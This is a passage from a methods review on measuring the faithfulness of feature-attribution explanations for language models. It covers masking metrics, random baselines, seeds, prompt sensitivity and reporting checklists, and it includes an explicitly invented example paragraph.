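Chan and colleagues advise researchers to "always adopt" comprehensiveness and sufficiency for their diagnosticity and speed. If diagnosticity and speed conflict, they would put diagnosticity first. Zaman and Srivastava also prioritise diagnosticity for written explanations, and favour tests, such as paraphrasing, that avoid unfamiliar inputs. Sarpong and Commey argue that no single metric is authoritative, and recommend using several diverse metrics and reporting any disagreements.

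Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are a sensible default, but they aren't very diverse, since both depend on the model's response to masked text. A test with planted words is a more independent check, although it requires training another model. The claim should decide which metric comes first:

| Claim | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| The model needed these words | Comprehensiveness |
| These words were enough for the prediction | Sufficiency |
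| The ranking is good from top to bottom | AOPC, one token at a time |
| Removing these words changes the decision | Fraction of tokens, with the share of inputs that never flip |
| The sizes of the scores are right | Infidelity |
| The method finds evidence the model is known to use | Precision on planted words |

If one method scores better on comprehensiveness and the other on sufficiency, the paper should report both results. Averaging them would hide that the first method is better at finding necessary words and the second at finding sufficient ones.

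Soft metrics hide each token in proportion to its score. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, they may penalise a method unfairly because of how much information its scores remove. A paper that uses soft metrics should also state the average share of the input that each method removed.

The researcher should also check that the explanation methods are being used to answer the same question, and Sarpong and Commey suggest a short procedure for this. Both methods should explain the same output and use the same units, such as whole words. The researcher then compares their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature, and reruns each method with more computation to see how much its scores change. Only differences that remain after these checks count as real disagreement. For example, LIME may do worse in a comparison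 only because it was run with too few altered copies of the text.

### Random baselines, inputs and seeds

A random baseline should mask as many tokens as the explanation does and use the same replacement function. *Unifying VXAI* lists 15 publications in the group for tests of whether an explanation differs from a random or naive one, which is one of its 41 groups. The results in *ICE* show why such a test is necessary. With deletion, explanations had a win rate below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. Three of the 18 win rates were between 48.7% and 49.6%, which could easily be chance with 500 inputs, but the lowest was 29.5%.

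Raw scores can hide such failures. Basu and Chakraborty also tested removing whole steps from models' written reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentiment task, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.86, but the win rate was only 20%, so removing random steps usually did at least as much damage as removing the selected ones.

For a single input, the number of random rankings limits what the test can prove. With M random rankings, the paper calculates

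p = (1 + number of random rankings that score at least as well) / (M + 1)

An explanation that beats 46 of 50 random rankings, as in the film example, has a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. It would have to beat at least 49 to get below 0.05. Even at that threshold, about 4% of random rankings would pass by chance, so a researcher who tests many inputs has to correct for the number of tests, as Basu and Chakraborty do.

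How many trained models a study needs depends on how general the claim is. One is enough for a claim about a deployed classifier, because it is the only model in question. A claim about an architecture needs more. Suppose a researcher trains three BERT and three RoBERTa models, and every BERT model scores higher than every RoBERTa model. If the architectures didn't differ, a complete split like this, in either direction, would still happen 10% of the time. With four models of each kind, the figure falls to 3%.

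A claim that one explanation method is better than another on BERT classifiers in general also needs models trained with several seeds. The researcher should calculate the difference between the methods on each model, then look at the differences together. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would win on every model 6% of the time with five models and 3% of the time with six.

Hase and colleagues used ten seeds and 500 test inputs for each dataset. They calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling both the inputs and the models with replacement and recalculating the score each time. Resampling only the inputs would treat the trained models as fixed and make the intervals too narrow for a claim about an architecture. Even with ten seeds, LIME's comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference was 47.6 ± 5.7 on a 100-point scale, so a three-point gap between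 single models on that dataset would mean little.

With generative models, results also vary with sampling and the wording of the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against treating one run as definitive and recommend measuring sensitivity to the prompt separately. In *ICE*, changing the prompt reversed the ranking of attention and gradients for GPT-2 on SST-2. Attention had a win rate of 72.7% and gradients 62.0% with the standard prompt, but 43.4% and 55.2% with a shorter one. GPT-2's accuracy was below 60% with both prompts, so a more capable model might be less sensitive to the prompt. A study of a generative model should still use several prompts and report the results for each.

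### Existing guidelines and checklists

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's other four guidelines, a faithfulness test should not rely on correct labels, human judgements of the explanation, users' performance on a task, or claims that a model is inherently interpretable. The rule about labels is easy to break by accident. Yoo and Qi, for example, measured the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label. When the model is wrong, the correct label is a class it didn't predict, so the score no longer tests the explanation of its prediction.

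Sarpong and Commey published a longer checklist in July 2026, for any study that uses feature attributions. Its ten items form three groups:

- *The question*: the model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed for display; the baseline.
- *The method*: the definition of a missing feature; the path or sampling strategy; the mathematical properties the method does and doesn't have; the approximation error, seeds and variance.
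- *The evidence*: a sanity check, such as whether the attribution changes when random numbers replace the model's weights; at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that may apply.

The checklist is presented as a proposal that the research community has not ratified. It is good at making an attribution reproducible, which matters because settings such as the baseline can determine whether integrated gradients works at all. It requires less detail about the faithfulness score, so a paper could satisfy it by naming a metric and giving its value. One of the checklist's own examples reports a score of 0.74 for adding features back to an image, without a random baseline, so readers can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

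### What to report about a masking score

These ten items supplement the checklist, and each prevents a particular misreading:

| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Formula and sign | Taking the worst sufficiency score for the best, or comparing averages with different divisors |
| Bins and rounding rule | Assuming that the order of the methods is the same at every level of masking |
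| Replacement function | Attributing to the missing words an effect of what replaced them |
| Tokens exempt from masking | Mistaking the loss of the question or instructions for the loss of evidence |
| Random baseline | Taking a high score for success when random words score as high |
| Score limits | Calling 0.25 poor when no ranking could exceed 0.30 |
| Share of inputs that never flip | Reading an average fraction of 0.5 as a typical flip halfway through the text |
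| Results by predicted class | Assuming that the average describes both classes |
| Intervals over inputs and seeds | Taking a result from one trained model for a property of its architecture |
| Any tuning on the metric | Taking successful optimisation for a more faithful explanation |

The share of tokens kept can change which method scores best. In *ICE*, GPT-2's attention scores on German text had a win rate of 47.2% when the test kept 10% of the tokens and 66.6% when it kept 50%. The win rate for gradients fell from 54.5% to 42.0%. Gradients therefore scored higher at the 10% level but lower at the 50% level, so papers should show the result for each level, at least in an appendix.

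Exemptions from masking are easy to leave out of a paper because they are often set deep in the code. Hase and colleagues never replace the question in tasks that pair a question with a document. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* exempts the special classification token that the model adds to its input. Both choices are reasonable, but a study that masks these tokens may get larger drops on the same data.

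Score limits take the most computation of the items to report. A paper can omit them if it only ranks methods on one model and doesn't call any score high or low. The random baseline takes much less computation and should appear in the same table as the scores. The formula, sign and replacement function fit in the table's caption.

### A model paragraph

The following paragraph shows how little space most of this takes. The study and all its numbers are invented.

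> We compared LIME and integrated gradients on one BERT classifier of film reviews, using 500 test reviews that it classified as positive and 500 as negative. We replaced all tokens except the start and end markers with the mask token, one at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability over all steps (higher is better). Sufficiency is the same average with the lowest-ranked tokens masked first (lower is better). Comprehensiveness was 0.52 for LIME and 0.44 for integrated gradients, a difference of 0.08 (95% interval from resampling the reviews: 0.06 to 0.10). Sufficiency was 0.15 for LIME and 0.19 for integrated gradients. Random rankings averaged 0.30 on both metrics, and the average score limits were 0.10 and 0.60 (beam size 5). When we used the attention mask instead of the mask token, the difference in comprehensiveness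 was 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08). LIME had higher comprehensiveness for both reviews classified as positive (0.36 against 0.30) and those classified as negative (0.68 against 0.58). The predicted class never changed for 31% of reviews with LIME's ranking and 33% with that of integrated gradients. All of these reviews were classified as positive, as was fully masked text. We chose both methods' settings on separate reviews, by how stable the rankings were, without looking at these scores. LIME also works by masking words, which may favour it here. We trained only one classifier, so the results apply only to it.

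A suitable conclusion for this study would be that, on this classifier, masking the words LIME ranks highest lowers confidence more than masking those integrated gradients ranks highest. The authors could add that this is evidence that LIME's ranking is more faithful, if they repeat the caveat about LIME's resemblance to the metric. They couldn't conclude that LIME is the better method for BERT or for film reviews.

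The random baseline has the same expected score on both metrics when masking continues to the last token, because a random ranking in reverse order is still a random ranking. Clearly different baselines would suggest a mistake in the code or too few random rankings.

### Rewriting a claim about two models

Yoo and Qi's suggestion that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT shows how to match a claim to its evidence. Their scores support this version:

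> "In our fine-tuned models, deleting LIME's ten highest-ranked words one after another lowered BERT's confidence in the correct label by an average of 8 to 33 percentage points, depending on the dataset. RoBERTa's average confidence changed by about one point or less."

The new version names the explanation method and the replacement function, limits the claim to the models tested, and describes what happened instead of calling it interpretability. The result could still come from a measurement error, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

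A shorter version can use Crothers and colleagues' term "sensitivity to iterative masking", as in "Our BERT models were more sensitive than our RoBERTa models to the deletion of words that LIME ranked highest." Unlike "interpretability", the term doesn't imply that a higher score is better. A paper can keep its metric's established name in the tables and use this wording in its conclusions.

Dropping the word "our" would make the sentence too general. Crothers and colleagues used a different explanation method and replacement function, and in their tests RoBERTa had the higher fidelity score on tweets about climate change.

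Edin and colleagues' normalised scores support the somewhat stronger claim that DecompX came closer to the best achievable comprehensiveness on a BERT model than on a RoBERTa model, both fine-tuned on IMDB. To extend this claim to BERT and RoBERTa in general, a researcher would need at least four trained models of each architecture, evidence that both handle masked text reliably, and the same result across several datasets and explanation methods.
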